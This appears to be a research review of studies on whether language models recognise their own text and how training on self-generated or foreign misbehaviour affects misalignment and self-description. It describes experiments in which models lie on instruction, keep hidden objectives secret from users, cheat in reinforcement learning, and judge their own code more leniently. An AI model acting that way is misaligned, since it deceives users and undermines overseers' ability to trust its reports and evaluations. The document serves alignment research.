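In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), each of ten models read texts by all ten and said whether it had written them. Always answering "no" would have been 90% accurate, but the models averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words. When asked to pick the author from the ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, which is about chance, and at least 94% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model. In one case, GPT-5 reasoned that it should say "no" because claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. A denial like that reflects a rule about how to answer, so it is weak evidence about what the model can detect.

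Models can score higher on some tests for reasons that have little to do with authorship. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested models on short Python programs. When a model saw one program and had to say whether it had written it, balanced accuracy was 49 to 58%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on a model's own programs and on others', so a model that always gives the same answer gets 50%. When a model chose between its own program and another model's, accuracy ranged from 29% to 84% depending on the pairing. Across 14 pairings, this accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the model's own program was the longer one. Models mostly claimed the longer, better documented program, so verbose models appeared to recognize their own work.

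Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, type annotations and local variable names from the programs. Ten of the twelve results they retested fell to about chance, but a classifier they had trained to attribute the programs was still right about most of the pairs. So the programs still contained evidence of who wrote them, but the models did not use it when asked.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement among earlier studies to differences in how those studies posed the question. They tested up to 21 models on summaries, conversations, safety questions and code. Models tended to claim whichever text they judged to be better. In side-by-side tests, the rate at which a model recognized its own text was closely related to the rate at which it preferred that text (R² between 0.61 and 0.89, depending on the type of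 text). Preference did not fully explain recognition, since most models were still estimated to score above chance against an equally capable opponent. This tendency complicates the study of misbehavior, because a model that claims good text and disclaims bad text will tend to disown bad advice regardless of who wrote it.

The entropy gap is largest when the text is in the assistant's turn, but St. Amand and colleagues found that typical accuracy was lower there than when the same kinds of text were in a user's message. Whatever lowers the entropy does not seem to improve the model's answers about who wrote the text.

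Fine-tuning can also readily change which texts a model claims to have written. The same team trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B to claim text that a Qwen model had written. The model also did this in question formats that were not in its training, and when it later acted as a judge, it ranked Qwen's text about one place higher on average than before. A fine-tuned model's claim that it wrote a text therefore may not reflect who actually wrote it.

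*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that models represent more about a text's authorship than their answers show. It covers the related question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Simple classifiers reading the activations of open models separated the two well, but the models' own answers did not, and often favored the wrong one. Post-training made the answers less sensitive to authorship on average. In a pilot test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German chat messages in the style of students and later identified at most 7% and 14% of their own messages, respectively, as AI-written. The test was hard because the messages were short and many had been revised to sound more human.

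Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on the chat messages. A small amount of training can connect the model's internal information to its answers, but apparently the connection can still be wrong for other kinds of text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes a similar gap in how a model recognizes its own text. The model's hidden states distinguish its text from other models', but its answer about a single text does not. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) suggests that the relevant signals are spread across most of the network's layers.

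### Authorship claims and the Assistant persona

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026), a follow-up to the entropy study, tested which texts a model would claim as its own while playing different characters. The experiment used Llama 3.1 70B, which does unusually well at this task. An opening instruction told the model to be one of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare, and each character wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. The model then read the summaries, either in character or as the default Assistant, and answered "Me" or "Someone else" when asked who had written them.

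As the Assistant, it gave "Me" a probability of 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's, although the same weights had produced both. For each character p, G. calculated an entropy gap:

ΔH_p = H_Assistant(text_p) − H_p(text_p).

The first term is the model's average entropy when it reads a character's text as the Assistant, and the second is its average entropy when it reads the same text as the character. A large gap means that the text is much more predictable when the model reads it as the character. Across the 22 characters, the gap correlated at −0.81 with the probability of "Me", so the Assistant tended to disclaim texts with a large gap.

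Low entropy alone does not make the model attribute a text to itself. The model had very low entropy on famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence, which it had presumably seen many times in training, but it almost never attributed them to itself. It did attribute summaries by the base version of Llama to itself, about as often as its own summaries. The answer "Me" seems to mean something like "this is what I would write", which is a sensible guess for a system with no record of what it wrote in other conversations.

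The simple comparison worked less well when the model judged texts in character. For the more distinctive characters, such as the pirate, a different comparison predicted the answers better:

ΔH_A = H_Assistant(text_g) − H_e(text_g),

where e is the character doing the judging and g is the character who wrote the text. A positive value means the text is more predictable to the judge than to the Assistant. G. tried 22 other characters in the Assistant's place, and the Assistant was among the three best reference points for seven of the eight most distinctive judges. For judges that resembled the Assistant, like the librarian, it was a poor reference point, ranking 15th or lower out of 23.

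G. suggests that the model compares two hypotheses, that its current character wrote the text or that the Assistant did, and favors whichever makes the text more probable. This would be a form of Bayesian inference. The Assistant would be the natural alternative because the other characters seem to be encoded as departures from it. The experiments don't test this mechanism, and all used a single model.

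There is some causal evidence, however. Pushing the model's activations along a direction related to entropy made it claim almost every summary as its own, including ones by people, and pushing them the other way made it disclaim almost every one. Most of this effect came from changing the activations before the summary began. Changing activations only on the summary itself never made the model claim a person's text.

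A model can disclaim its own output when it wrote that output in character, which is important for research on trained-in misbehavior. Self-generated misbehavior usually comes from a model instructed to misbehave, so by G.'s measure it might be closer to the pirate's summaries than to the librarian's. If so, a null result from such data could mean either that authorship doesn't matter or that the model treated its own examples as somebody else's. Experimenters could check by asking the untrained model, as the Assistant, whether it wrote the examples.

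### Text placed in the model's own turn

A prefill is text that someone else puts in the model's turn. Prefilling resembles fine-tuning more closely than the tests above do, because a training example written by another author also presents that author's words as the assistant's response.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the answer to be a random word such as "bread". When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a pattern of activity representing bread to the model's activations before the forced word. This time the model often said the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the pattern after the word did not have a similar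 effect.

The model's answer therefore depended partly on its internal state before the word appeared, not only on how odd the word looked afterwards. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable, and the result concerns single words. But it is evidence that a model can use something other than style or quality when it claims text as its own.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama 3.1 70B. When a user asks the model to think of a food and describe it, the choice of food is usually fixed before the model writes anything. If a prefill then starts to describe haggis, the model can often report, when asked, that the opening was not its own. The researchers replaced the information stored from the user's request with information from a request to describe haggis, and the model mostly stopped reporting that the opening was not its own. The part of the replacement along the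 entropy and surprise directions had no effect on the report. The model's report and the drop in entropy thus appear to rely on different mechanisms, which may be why one can be so much more reliable than the other.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant figures for misaligned text. The researchers gave models transcripts in which the assistant had already taken badly misaligned actions. Each model continued the transcript, then said whether the earlier assistant messages were its own. Claude Opus 4.5 had written none of the earlier messages, and it correctly answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

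The test included no misaligned transcripts that Claude Opus 4.5 had written itself, because such transcripts are very hard to obtain. Those cases matter most for the question of how source affects self-attribution. A model that attributed all misconduct to another author would have scored just as well, so the 88% doesn't show how often Claude Opus 4.5 recognizes another author's text.

Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner test with harmless preferences, such as whether the model would pick indie games or blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 never disowned an answer it had really given. It correctly disowned 9 to 35% of prefilled answers that went against its usual preference, depending on where the prefill was. When models continued a conversation containing a replaced turn, they almost never mentioned the replacement. Models can therefore tell some foreign turns from their own, but they mostly don't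 show it unless someone asks.

On records of software tasks, some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were also more likely to claim successful attempts than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successes. Wang and colleagues suggest that these answers mix up who produced the work with who deserves credit or blame for it. If so, a misaligned model's denial that it wrote bad advice could reflect the quality of the advice rather than who wrote it. A study would need good and bad text from each source to separate the two.

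### Stated and true authorship

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk and tested whether the ratings depended on authorship, without ever asking "did you write this?" They varied who had actually produced the action, what the prompt said about its author, and whether the action appeared in a user's message or in the model's own turn.

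Telling a model who wrote a piece of insecure code had little effect on how it rated the code. A given model's average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to that model, to another model or to nobody. Actual authorship did affect the ratings when the code was in the model's own turn. Models rated code more leniently there, most of all when they had written it, and the leniency was often much smaller or absent for another model's code.

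One measure of the damage is the probability that a rater scores a working piece of code higher than a broken one. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a fresh conversation, this probability was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the code was in an earlier assistant turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in a single response. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the probability stayed at 0.99 even if the code was in the assistant's turn. Each comparison uses the same code in different positions, so the leniency can't be explained by a preference for a particular style or by the model's own code being better.

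The pattern was less consistent outside coding. In computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted noticeably even though another source had produced the actions. On essays and multiple-choice questions, the effect was weaker and varied among models. The coding experiments are still the best evidence that true authorship can influence a model's judgment without anyone mentioning it.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) appear to have found the opposite. Ten models each chose 20 elements for a story from a fixed list of 200, then scored such selections on a seven-point scale. The elements were already written, so there was no prose style to recognize. The true source of a selection made no difference to its score, but selections labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, while those labeled as another language model's averaged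 about 4.5.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Chae and colleagues paired selections that the same judge had already scored almost equally without labels, which largely removed any effect of the true source in advance. They treat the absence of such an effect as a check that the matching worked. Their label effect is also modest, at about 7% of the scale's range, while the differences that Khullar and colleagues call small are up to about 5% of theirs. A label seems to have a small effect in both studies. Only the coding experiments put the model's own work back in its own turn.

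A fine-tuning example resembles the coding experiments more than the labeled selections, since the response is in the assistant's turn without naming its author. This somewhat supports the prediction that a model attributes misbehavior to itself more readily when it generated the examples. But the effect in the coding experiments was leniency, so a model trained on its own bad advice might see the advice as more typical of itself and also rate it as less harmful. Its self-description could then look better than that of a model trained on another author's examples, even if it identified more with the behavior.

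### From reading to training

In all these experiments, a model reads text in a prompt and the researchers examine its entropy, activations or answer. The experiments do not show that a model forms any lasting representation of who wrote a text while training on it.

During supervised fine-tuning, a model probably has the information it needs to tell its own text from another author's. It processes each response token by token in the assistant's turn, much as it would a prefill, so its activations presumably track how surprising the response is. But the training objective doesn't reward the model for storing that the text was surprising or that it conflicted with what the model was about to generate. The surprise affects how much the weights change, which could alter the strength of the learned behavior without recording who wrote the examples.

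Training also reduces the difference in predictability that it would have to record. As a model learns from another author's examples, they become more predictable to it, and after several passes they may be about as predictable as its own writing. Going by G.'s results, the model might then claim to have written them. That claim would reflect the weights at the end of training, and a copy trained on self-generated examples might well make the same claim.

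To test whether the source of the examples has a lasting effect, researchers could train two matched copies of a model, one on misbehavior the model generated itself and the other on misbehavior with the same content from another author. They could measure how predictable the examples are to each copy at saved checkpoints, and continue training until the examples are equally predictable and both copies misbehave equally often. If the copies still differed in how far they attributed the misbehavior to themselves, some effect of the source would have persisted through training.

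## What changes when the training text is the model's own

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of self-attribution in models trained on their own text and models trained on text from other sources. A similar comparison exists for behavior, and separate research has found that the source of the training text can change a model's stated preferences. Both results depend on the effect of fine-tuning a model on text to which it already assigns high probability.

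### Surprise and the size of an update

For a response y of T tokens to a request x, the average surprise is

S(y | x) = −(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y_<t),

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the part of the response before it. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower this number, averaged over the training set. Take an answer that consists of a single token. If the model already gives it a probability of 0.5, its surprise is −log 0.5, or 0.69 nats. If the model gives it a probability of 0.02, its surprise is 3.9 nats.

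Training also pushes the model harder toward the more surprising answer. A model computes a raw score for every token, then converts the scores into probabilities. The push on the score of the token in the example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The value of 1 − p is 0.5 for the first answer and 0.98 for the second, but it would be only 0.001 for an answer the model was already 99.9% sure to give. Over the same number of examples, foreign text will therefore usually change a model more than its own text.

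### Why unedited samples teach almost nothing

Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time, and then trains on its own unedited answers. Each "yes" raises the score for "yes" in proportion to 0.1, and each "no" lowers it in proportion to 0.9. Because "yes" answers are nine times as common, the average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The same cancellation happens for any model and any set of possible responses. If ∇ stands for the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight, then

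E_{y∼p}[∇ log p(y)] = Σ_y p(y) · ∇p(y)/p(y) = ∇ Σ_y p(y) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses this identity in a proof.

The training loss leads to the same conclusion. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, split the expected surprise of a response into two parts:

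expected surprise = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p).

Here q is the distribution that produced the text, p is the distribution of the model in training, and H is entropy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprise from predicting with p when the text came from q, and it is zero only when the two are identical. A model that trains on its own samples under the same prompt starts with q = p, so KL is zero and the only surprise left is entropy, which training cannot remove.

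This is exactly true only on average, and only for the first training step. Real training sets are finite, and models often go through them several times, so the model changes while the samples stay the same. In a small experiment for a Harvard course on AI safety, Llama 3.2 1B trained for eight passes on its own responses to 6,000 ordinary requests. A GPT-4o judge's rating of its alignment rose from 77 to 88 out of 100, and its coherence rose from 87 to 92. A copy trained on responses by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the same requests scored 80 for alignment and 75 for coherence. So training on its own text can evidently change a model, perhaps by making it more likely to give the answers it already favored. The model was tiny, and none of the data were meant to be harmful.

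Self-generated examples can teach something systematic only if the process that produced them differs from the model as it is during training. Filtering the model's responses is enough to create a difference. If a filter keeps a fraction f of the responses to a request, the KL divergence of the filtered distribution from the original is −log f, so keeping half of them leaves 0.69 nats per response to learn. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) notes that many methods for training a model on its own output add such a filter or score, for example a check that the answer is correct.

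Experimenters can also train a model on its own text without the prompt that produced it. Hu and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 7B to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. The average surprise of those numbers was 0.410 with the instruction and 0.516 with the model's default prompt. A copy trained without the instruction therefore has roughly 0.106 to learn, and it can learn this by behaving as if the instruction were still there. Betley and colleagues used this procedure to make their sinister number sequences, and it also produced most of the training text used in the introspection adapter work.

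### Lies with a built-in excuse

An inoculation prompt is an instruction that developers add during training to ask for or excuse a bad behavior, so that the prompt accounts for the behavior without a change in the model's character. Developers hope the model will behave well once the prompt is removed. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether this works better when a model is trained on its own text. They were mainly concerned with conditional misalignment, which appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training examples.

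The Obvious Lies dataset starts from 30,000 trivia questions on topics such as capital cities and chemical symbols. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each answered them under a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the user's message) asking for obviously incorrect answers to trivia and truthful help with everything else. For example, when asked for Mars's position from the Sun, GPT-4.1 said it was the eleventh planet and Qwen said it was the 47th. An arbitrary filter discarded any response containing a word that began with "a", and a GPT-4o judge then removed refusals, correct answers and lies that came with a hint or disclaimer. This left 6,000 questions that both models had answered confidently but incorrectly.

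One copy of GPT-4.1 was trained on its own lies and another on Qwen's, both with the original instruction still in place. Each copy then answered eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. With the inoculation prompt present, 11.6% of answers were misaligned from the copy trained on its own lies and 21.6% from the copy trained on Qwen's. When the prompt instead asked for "obvious answers" or "right answers" to trivia, the copy trained on its own lies gave no misaligned answers.

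The experiment's rationale comes from the training loss, which pushes a model to change most where it predicts the training text poorly. When instructed to lie, GPT-4.1 already produces its own kind of lies with about the right probabilities, so training on them teaches it little except the effect of the filter. Qwen's lies are still improbable to GPT-4.1 under the same instruction, so the model has to change to fit them. Because the instruction is present in every example, that change can become tied to it.

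The result did not hold for every model. The table gives the rate of misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt present.

| Model trained | Filter on the responses | Own lies | Foreign lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No word beginning with "a" | 11.6% | 21.6% (by Qwen3-32B) |
| Qwen3-32B | No word beginning with "a" | About 12% | About 12% (by GPT-4.1) |
| Qwen3-32B | No "was", at least 12 words | 2.3% | 11.5% (by GPT-4.1) |
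| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No word beginning with "s", at most 8 words | 2.1% | 18.4% (by Qwen3-32B) |
| Qwen3-32B | No word beginning with "s", at most 8 words | 15.1% | 16.1% (by DeepSeek-V3.1) |

The last two rows used a longer prompt that presented the wrong answers as a game. Dubiński and colleagues reasonably conclude that self-generated data are not a reliable remedy across models. They argue that Qwen's gap under the second filter arose because GPT-4.1's lies had become more unfamiliar to Qwen, since only 17% of GPT-4.1's responses passed that filter.

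Most of the change between the two filters was in Qwen's rate after its own lies, which fell from about 12% to 2.3%, while its rate after foreign lies hardly moved. The "a" filter kept only 22% of Qwen's own responses, so the filtering alone left about 1.5 nats per response to learn, by the formula above. The second filter kept 45%, which left about 0.8 nats. Qwen's "own" lies under the "a" filter were therefore a heavily selected sample of what it would have written, which may be why training on them had an effect similar to training on foreign lies. The second dataset was also smaller, with 4,400 questions, so this explanation is only plausible.

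Including an explanation in the response can have a similar effect to training a model on its own text. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on lies written by Qwen3-32B, which reasoned step by step before each one, along the lines of "the user wants an incorrect answer, so I should say...". DeepSeek gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time when the training data included this reasoning and 6.3% when it didn't. In the reverse experiment, including DeepSeek's reasoning left Qwen's rate at 17%.

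### A scale of foreignness

The five training sets sorted by surprise allow a finer comparison than text from two authors does. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B on each set, three times with the inoculation prompt and three times without it, then tested every copy with the prompt present.

For inoculated copies of DeepSeek, misalignment rose from 0.2% on the least surprising set (average surprise 0.53) to 8.7% on the fourth set (1.60), then fell to 7.4% on the most surprising set. Inoculated copies of Qwen went from 2.7% to 15.8% over the same four steps. Sorting by surprise also partly sorts by content, since the less probable lies may be stranger or phrased differently, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of authorship. But it does show that making the text even slightly more foreign to the model affects misalignment.

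Without inoculation, the pattern disappeared. DeepSeek's rate stayed between 17.9% and 24.9%, trending slightly downward as the data became more foreign. Qwen's ranged from 5.8% to 17.3% and was roughly flat.

This matters a great deal for self-attribution, because a model that picks up a fault in ordinary training usually has no instruction excusing it. The loss again offers an explanation, since a model's own lies no longer have low loss once the instruction is gone. DeepSeek would hardly ever answer an easy question wrongly without being told to, so it has a lot to learn from any of the five sets, and the remaining differences due to who wrote the set are small by comparison.

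### Own and foreign misbehavior without an excuse

The same researchers also compared sources of training text using insecure code and bad security advice. Half of their training sets kept a request that excused the behavior, such as a teacher's need for examples of vulnerable code, and the other half had a plain request. The table gives the misalignment rate for the excused sets on test questions with a similar classroom framing, and for the plain sets on the ordinary questions.

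| Model and task | Excused, own | Excused, foreign | Plain, own | Plain, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 0% | 8.0% | 28.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code, second version | 0.05% | 7.3% | 26.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice | 0% | 11.6% | 76.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice | 1.3% | 3.3% | 46.4% | 51.4% |

When the request excused the behavior, self-generated data did better every time, though only slightly for Qwen. When it didn't, neither source was consistently better. GPT-4.1 became less misaligned when trained on its own insecure code than on Claude's, but more misaligned when trained on its own bad security advice than on Qwen's.

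Even the 29-point gap on insecure code is weaker evidence than it looks. The second version of that experiment used the same Claude-written dataset for the foreign condition and changed only how GPT-4.1 generated its code, which let about 5,900 tasks through the filters instead of 4,500. The rate after foreign data still fell from 57.7% to 35.8%. This 22-point drop apparently came from the change in which tasks survived filtering or from ordinary variation between training runs, and it is almost as large as the gap between the model's own code and foreign code.

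The experimenters requested all the self-generated misbehavior in these experiments, including the insecure code in the plain condition, where they removed the request before training. None of the datasets contain misbehavior that a model produced without being asked, such as cheating during reinforcement learning.

The misalignment rates also measure behavior, specifically how often a model gave a harmful answer. Nobody asked these models whether they were harmful, whether they had written the examples, or which of two described systems they resembled. The plain condition does show that training on a model's own text is enough to make it broadly misaligned, so a misaligned character need not come from imitating somebody else. If self-ratings followed behavior as closely as they did across Vaugrante and colleagues' models, copies trained on their own misbehavior and copies trained on misbehavior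 from another source would probably describe themselves about equally badly when nothing excused the misbehavior. This is a guess, since other models have misbehaved at high rates while calling themselves aligned.

The excused condition is even harder to interpret. A model that misbehaves only when it sees a certain prompt might call itself harmful when the prompt is present and harmless otherwise, or harmless in both cases. Asking these copies the existing self-rating questions, with and without the prompt, would take few resources and would come close to the missing experiment. The direction of any effect is hard to predict from other kinds of training, because a model learning to admit mistakes apparently benefits more from training on mistakes it never makes.

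### Preferences that depend on who wrote the numbers

Subliminal learning comes closest to showing that the source of training text can change how a model describes itself. Cloud and others introduced the term in July 2025 in work on hidden signals in number sequences. A "teacher" model has some trait, such as a preference for owls, and generates text unrelated to it. The experimenters remove anything that mentions the trait and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names the owl more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

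Hu and colleagues point out that when the teacher is the same model as the student plus a prompt, the student trains on self-generated text, produced under a prompt that is no longer present. When the teacher is a different model with the same prompt, the text is foreign. Both datasets look like lists of numbers to a human reader.

Cloud and others found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and Qwen 2.5 7B, mostly when teacher and student shared a base model. A later paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), reports that Qwen 2.5 7B named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training and in up to 50.4% after training on numbers from a copy of itself that favored wolves.

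In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why the source matters. They measured the average shift that a prompt like "You love cats" causes in the teacher's activations and treated that shift as a steering vector. Fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in much the same direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Undoing the corresponding shift in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

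Adding such a vector to a model has some effects that make sense to a reader, like more talk of cats, and others peculiar to that model, like slightly different probabilities for certain numbers. Filtering removes the first kind but leaves the second. A student with the same internal representation can predict those numbers better by learning the vector, and it then acquires the love of cats too. A different model represents cats along another direction, so learning its own version of the vector doesn't help it predict the numbers. In one test, steering OLMo 3 7B toward a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with that trait.

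This resembles what Bozoukov and colleagues found for gambling and insecure code, where a single direction was enough to produce both a behavior and a description of it. But the students in these experiments have seen no examples of the preference.

### How strict the dependence is

Transfer between different models happens, but it is usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, some of which differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. They trained teacher models to prefer an animal, then trained student models on numbers the teachers generated. They compared each student with control students trained by an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median gain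 among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
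| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A preference can transfer between models that don't share a base model, but less of it transfers as the models become less alike. In rare cases the gain was large, up to 61 points, even between Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order. Any model may be able to pick up part of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92% of the preference, but OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36%.

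Richer text can also carry traits between models. Hu and colleagues took a large public collection of paired responses and used a small OLMo model to select the pairs that best fitted an instruction to flatter the user. Training on these pairs made four unrelated models more sycophantic.

A shared base model does not guarantee transfer either. In experiments with open models, students based on Llama 3 barely changed. The trait was still detectable in their training data. A search for the prompt that best explained the numbers usually found one naming the right animal. Adding 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during both training and testing brought out the preference. A null result for self-description could likewise come from the details of training, even if the text contains the relevant information.

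Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect a fragile product of low-rank fine-tuning. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. The 50.4% for wolves required using the same system prompt, which tells the model it is Qwen, in training and testing. With an empty prompt, the figure dropped to 12.9%. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, but Tang and colleagues saw it in a small Pythia model, so the conditions for transfer are still in dispute.

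### What a stated preference shows

"My favorite animal is the wolf" is a trivial self-description, but it may not show that the student has acquired a preference rather than a tendency to mention wolves. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises this objection to studies in which the teacher always likes the thing it mentions, since either change would produce the same answer. Blank and colleagues provide some evidence for a preference. They remark that a student with an acquired love of cats never names the cat when asked for its least favorite animal, which a tendency to mention cats would not predict.

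The student's self-description can also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured changes in related traits, such as preferences for other colors when the teacher favors emerald. Students often shifted toward these too, sometimes more than toward the teacher's favorite.

The source of the numbers can change what a model says about itself, even when the numbers are equally innocuous. There is no sign that the student model recognizes the numbers as its own, and the steering-vector explanation doesn't require it to.

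It is uncertain how much of this applies to explicit misbehavior. Training on numbers from a misaligned copy can make a student model misaligned, so the effect isn't limited to preferences for animals. But any model can learn from the meaning of an openly harmful answer, whoever wrote it, and that meaning probably outweighs any hidden signal. The hidden signal's effect would be easiest to see in examples that are only slightly bad.

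### Own text, another model's judgment

The experiments so far treat the author of the text as the source of the lesson. The two can come apart. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and a teacher only scores them, token by token. Training then minimizes

E_{y∼p_S} Σ_t [log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t) − log p_T(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where p_S is the student and p_T the teacher. The average of the bracket over the student's own text is a KL divergence. It is zero if the teacher agrees with the student, and otherwise it pulls the student toward the teacher.

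Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, used this method with teachers fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice. For Llama 3.1 8B, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. Students that imitated the teachers' harmless text reached 57.6%, and students that trained only on their own responses to harmless requests, scored by a teacher, reached 67.2%. In a similar experiment, removing the few misaligned responses from the student's text before each update made no real difference.

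A variation with Qwen3-14B separates the effect of the responses' author from that of the teacher more clearly. The teacher had learned to misbehave when tutoring people on medical topics, and a different model, misaligned on summaries of sports texts, wrote the responses. After training, the student's misalignment averaged 51.7% over four kinds of request, compared with 52.8% when the medical model had also written the responses. With the sports model as teacher, the two figures were 12.8% and 16.4%. The teacher determined what kind of misbehavior the student picked up, and the author of the responses made little difference. The requests did matter, since the Llama students reached only 24.5% when they trained on their own answers to mathematics problems.

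Reinforcement learning has the same structure, with a reward in place of the teacher's scores. A model that learns to cheat on a test does so in its own words, from attempts it was already fairly likely to make, but the training signal comes from whatever graded those attempts. Such a model might readily treat the cheating as its own if self-description depends on who wrote the text, but the familiar wording may make little difference if it depends on the source of the signal. Askin and colleagues measured only harmful answers, but their method could distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter could keep the same teacher, change who writes the responses, and then ask each student to describe itself.

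## Learning to admit one's own mistakes or another's

The closest published comparison comes from research on honesty. Chaurasia, Tan and Li trained copies of GPT-4.1 to admit either mistakes the model really makes or mistakes it never makes. They hoped that training on the model's own mistakes would teach honesty just as well and reduce accuracy less. It did reduce accuracy less, but the copies trained on mistakes the model never makes were much more honest in new situations.

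### Self-report fine-tuning

The experiment uses self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model on dialogues in which it answers a question and then truthfully says whether its answer was false. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) started with 385 high-school questions written by GPT-4.1, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each question appears in two dialogues, one for each answer. For example, a user asks for the term for cell death due to injury or disease. The assistant correctly answers "necrosis" in one dialogue and wrongly answers "apoptosis", a cell's orderly self-destruction, in the other. When the user asks whether it was telling the truth, the assistant says yes in the first dialogue and "No, I was not telling the truth" in the second.

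The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the resulting 770 dialogues for three epochs. The training covered both of the assistant's turns, so the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them. On new questions of the same kind, it answered falsely 39% of the time. When the experimenters put a right or wrong answer in its turn and asked about it, the model correctly identified the answer as right or wrong 96% of the time.

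A model trained to give a false answer might be lying, but it might also believe the answer or give it by reflex. *Did you lie* surveys seven families of models with trained-in behaviors and reports only limited evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. The self-report model seems to be an exception, since it could still tell false answers from true ones.

Li and colleagues then tested whether practice on exam questions would make the model admit to something more serious. They gave GPT-4.1 tasks with a hidden objective in the system prompt and strict orders to keep it secret. In one, it tutored a user while trying to obtain the user's email address. In another, it booked travel for conference visitors while favoring American Airlines, despite the higher fares. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective, and scored the answers with

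F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

where the precision P is the share of admissions that were true, and the recall R is the share of cases with a hidden objective in which the model admitted to it. The untrained GPT-4.1 never admitted to one and scored 0. After self-report fine-tuning, the average over four tasks was 0.98, with false admissions in at most 1% of trials without a hidden objective. The trained model also revealed 28 to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. The untrained model revealed none, even after the experimenters placed an admission in its own turn for it to build on.

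The trained model was less forthcoming when asked whether it was causing harm. One reason may be that some of the objectives were not obviously harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that post-training makes models reluctant to call themselves "harmful" or "unsafe". If they are right, self-ratings on a scale from harmless to harmful may understate what a model would admit if the question were worded differently.

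The hidden objectives were in the prompt, so the model only had to report instructions it could still read. Li and colleagues warn that the result may not extend to objectives acquired in training. Their tests mostly measure whether a model is willing to tell the truth about itself, rather than whether it has the information to do so.

### Own mistakes and foreign mistakes

A model that answers so many easy questions falsely may be useful for audits, but not for much else. To remove this side effect, Chaurasia and colleagues put every question from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice benchmark, to GPT-4.1 ten times. They treated the share of samples that gave an answer as the model's belief in it:

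belief(y | x) = (number of samples that answered y) / 10.

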